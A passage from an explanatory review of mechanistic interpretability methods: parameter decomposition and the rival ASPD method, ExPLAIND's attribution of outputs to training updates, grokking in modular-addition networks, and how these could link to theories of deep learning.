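Most parts of the query and key matrices had weight in every head of their layer. These parts would look diffuse on a test like Xu's head-purity test, but some had a clear function. Removing one query part greatly reduced attention to recent words in every head that normally attended to them, while removing other query parts had little effect. A change spread over many heads can therefore still do something simple.

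The method also shows that a circuit can look complete when it isn't. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues found six parts that were enough to raise this to 0.895. Some carried information from "princess" to the next position, and others detected the verb. But when an adversary could choose how to ablate the remaining parts, the probability fell below 0.0005. A larger set of 150 parts kept it at 0.443 under the same attack. The six parts were sufficient under one particular ablation, but they did not include everything the model needed to suppress other answers.

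Parts that are always in use are a weak point of this method. The query part for recent words was important at 96.7% of positions, and its main partner in the key matrix at 99.8%. In an online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one participant said that the method would struggle to separate several circuits in a layer if every input used all of them. Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network uses all five of its frequencies for every question, so a preference for few parts per input gives no reason to assign each frequency its own part. The method might instead divide the MLP by which neurons are active, without ever isolating the circles.

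### Larger models

The team's announcement, narrated on LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), describes parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Results from a competing group, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), suggest that this is premature. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, they trained Goodfire's method and their own, ASPD, on one weight matrix from each of three larger models.

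ASPD uses a single list of active entries for two purposes. The list rebuilds the residual stream, as an SAE would, and also switches the weight parts on and off. Its training signal is the output of the matrix itself, so it doesn't have to pass through all the later layers. To measure whether parts were interpretable, Cao and colleagues showed a language model four texts that activated a part and one that didn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing scores 0.20. They also removed selected parts from the weights and compared how well the effect stayed on the intended features with the same figure for random parts:

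| Measure | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Odd one out, Goodfire's method | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Precision of edits relative to random parts, ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Precision of edits relative to random parts, Goodfire's method | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Goodfire's method performed at about chance on the two largest models. Ignoring parts of low importance didn't fix this, though it had helped in Bushnaq and colleagues' own tests. A rival team made this comparison using single matrices, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues designed the method for whole networks, so better settings might help.

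ASPD achieves its scores partly because it has to meet fewer requirements. Cao and colleagues stopped requiring that the parts add up to the original weights and that unimportant parts be removable in any combination, because these requirements had mixed or harmful effects on their measures. This brings ASPD closer to a transcoder, which they show is a special case of their approach. ASPD's parts are easier to understand, but it is less certain that the network uses them.

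Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small, the largest language model that either team decomposed as a whole. Some of the resulting parts correspond to known steps of the name task. For example, one attention head normally helps suppress the repeated name, and removing one query part and one key part from that head greatly weakened its attention to the name. This is evidence that the two parts help direct the head's attention there. However, the team could only partly explain several of the parts they found.

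### Tracing an output back through training

ExPLAIND takes a record of training and divides a network's output among the updates that produced it. Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, start from the fact that a network's final output is its initial output plus all the changes along the way:

f(x; θ_N) = f(x; θ_0) + Σ_t ḡ_t(x) · (θ_(t+1) − θ_t)

Here ḡ_t(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, averaged along the straight line from one set of weights to the next. This averaging makes the sum exact. For example, suppose the output is θ² and one step takes θ from 1 to 2, so the output rises by 3. The gradient, 2θ, is 2 at the start of the step, and multiplying it by the step length of 1 gives a rise of only 2. The average gradient over the step is 3, which gives the correct rise of 3.

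Each AdamW update is a sum of contributions from individual training examples and from weight decay. If two examples had contributed 0.8 and 0.3 to the step above and weight decay −0.1, their shares of the rise would be 2.4, 0.9 and −0.3. ExPLAIND calculates such a share for every combination of training step, weight and example. Adding up the relevant shares gives the influence of a layer, a stage of training or a group of examples.

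The averages have to be approximated by sampling points along each step. With 100 points, the sum reproduced every decision of a transformer trained on addition modulo 113, but with 10 points it matched only 75%. For a network and task of the size Xu used, trained for 4,000 steps, the full table of shares for a single question would contain about 5 × 10¹⁴ numbers. Adding up the gradients of all the training examples first makes the calculation much smaller, but then we can't tell how much each example contributed.

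### What ExPLAIND found about grokking

Eichin and colleagues' addition network had memorised its training examples by about step 800 and reached 100% test accuracy at step 1,939. During memorisation, the output layer had the most influence on the predictions. The influence of the attention layer and the first MLP layer peaked next. In the last stage, the embedding and output layers became the most influential, and weight decay also mattered more. Eichin and colleagues conclude that the middle layers form a usable procedure first, and that test accuracy jumps when the outer layers align with it. This refines Nanda and colleagues' account of the last stage as the removal of memorised answers.

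They tested the idea by transplanting layers. They put the trained attention layer and first MLP layer into a new network and started everything else from random values. The network generalised within 200 steps and skipped the usual memorisation stage. Transplanting the attention layer alone had the same effect. Layers from step 1,539 also worked, with slightly lower final accuracy. Putting the final outer layers into earlier copies of the network improved their predictions, while other swaps made them worse.

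These results are compatible with Xu's finding that addition networks learn faster when their attention weights receive almost no useful updates, because trained attention can be a shortcut to the solution even if a network can find another way without it. Transplanting also changes the size of the weights, which affects how quickly networks grok. Shuffling the weights within each transplanted layer would keep their sizes but destroy the learned procedure, so it would show how much of the speed-up came from size alone.

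Identifying the steps and layers required no knowledge of the task, but finding out what the network had learned did. When Eichin and colleagues sorted the examples by a + b, they saw training examples increasingly influence questions with related answers, in a pattern that became cyclical. The cyclical pattern repeats every 113, as every wave in this task does, so it doesn't show which frequencies the network uses.

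ExPLAIND also analyzes EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion weights, using 37 saved copies of the model. The calculation took about 15 minutes per copy on one high-end chip. Most of the improvement came from the MLPs up to about step 60,000, and the attention layers contributed more after that. The calculated changes closely match the measured changes for one simulated update at each saved copy. The calculation doesn't cover the thousands of real updates between copies, so the shares don't add up to the finished model's output as they do for the small networks.

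Eichin and colleagues caution that ExPLAIND is not designed to give causal explanations. A training example's share measures what it contributed in the actual training run, but removing the example would also have changed every later update. Their scores were good at identifying unnecessary weights in a small image network, but all the methods they tried, including their own, did poorly at predicting the effect of removing training examples.

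The same sum could help with Xu's question if one divided it by direction instead of by individual weight. The contribution of movement along v_1 during a step is

(ḡ_t(x) · v_1)(v_1 · (θ_(t+1) − θ_t))

Adding this up over training, with v_1 recalculated for each window, would show how much of the right answer's lead came through the strongest direction. Xu's blocking experiment tested whether the network needed the strong directions, while this calculation would measure how much it used them in a normal run. Comparing the result with the same sum for weaker directions would give "drive" a more precise meaning.

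### The methods compared

The table sets the three methods beside Xu's functional modes:

| Method | Needs a basis known in advance? | Cost | Causal tests | What it explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centroids | No, but the outputs' coordinates affect the result | 1.1 to 5 times the extraction time of activations | Altering neurons to rank them; one known neuron found | The finished computation; repeatable during training |
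| Parameter decomposition | No | A new decomposition must be trained for each model | Random, adversarial and targeted removal of parts | The finished computation |
| ExPLAIND | Not for steps and layers, but needed to find the cyclical pattern | Saved copies of the weights and up to 100 gradients per step | Layer transplants and removal of weights | Learning |
| Functional modes | Yes, to group the inputs | Saved copies and a run over all inputs per direction | Blocking the directions didn't delay learning | Learning |

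Parameter decomposition has the strongest causal tests, but it has been used to explain finished models. ExPLAIND covers learning, but its units are usually entire layers, so it can show that the attention layer mattered at step 1,000 but not what the layer computed. The two could be combined by decomposing the finished weights and then using ExPLAIND's sum to find when each part began to contribute and which training examples shaped it. This would connect the finished computation to how it was learned without requiring the algebra of the task, at least where different inputs use different parts.

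Another option is to decompose the change in the weights. Cao and colleagues suggest doing this to find out which mechanisms extra training changed in a language model, but they leave it for future work. It would more directly address the practical problem raised by Xu's results than comparing two lists of SAE features would.

### Joining theories of training to the study of mechanisms

None of these methods predicts what a network will learn. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory able to do so is beginning to emerge, which they call learning mechanics. Researchers already know the exact rule by which a network's weights change and can record every weight and gradient, but so many of them interact that prediction is difficult. Simon and colleagues therefore expect a successful theory to give up detail and predict broad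 quantities, such as the average error, much as physicists describe a gas without following each molecule.

Some researchers see the study of mechanisms as the biology of deep learning and learning mechanics as its physics, and expect each to help the other. Work by He and colleagues on modular addition, which predicts each neuron's wave from its starting weights, is a small example of combining the two.

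Simon and colleagues also expect their theory to fail in many small or handcrafted settings, and modular arithmetic is both small and handcrafted. The theory may therefore be least reliable in the networks that provide most of the evidence about functional modes. Xu proposes that weight decay dominates the strong directions in networks with spare capacity. This proposal is a better candidate for this kind of theory because it concerns a single measurable share, and researchers could test it by training language models of increasing size on the same text.
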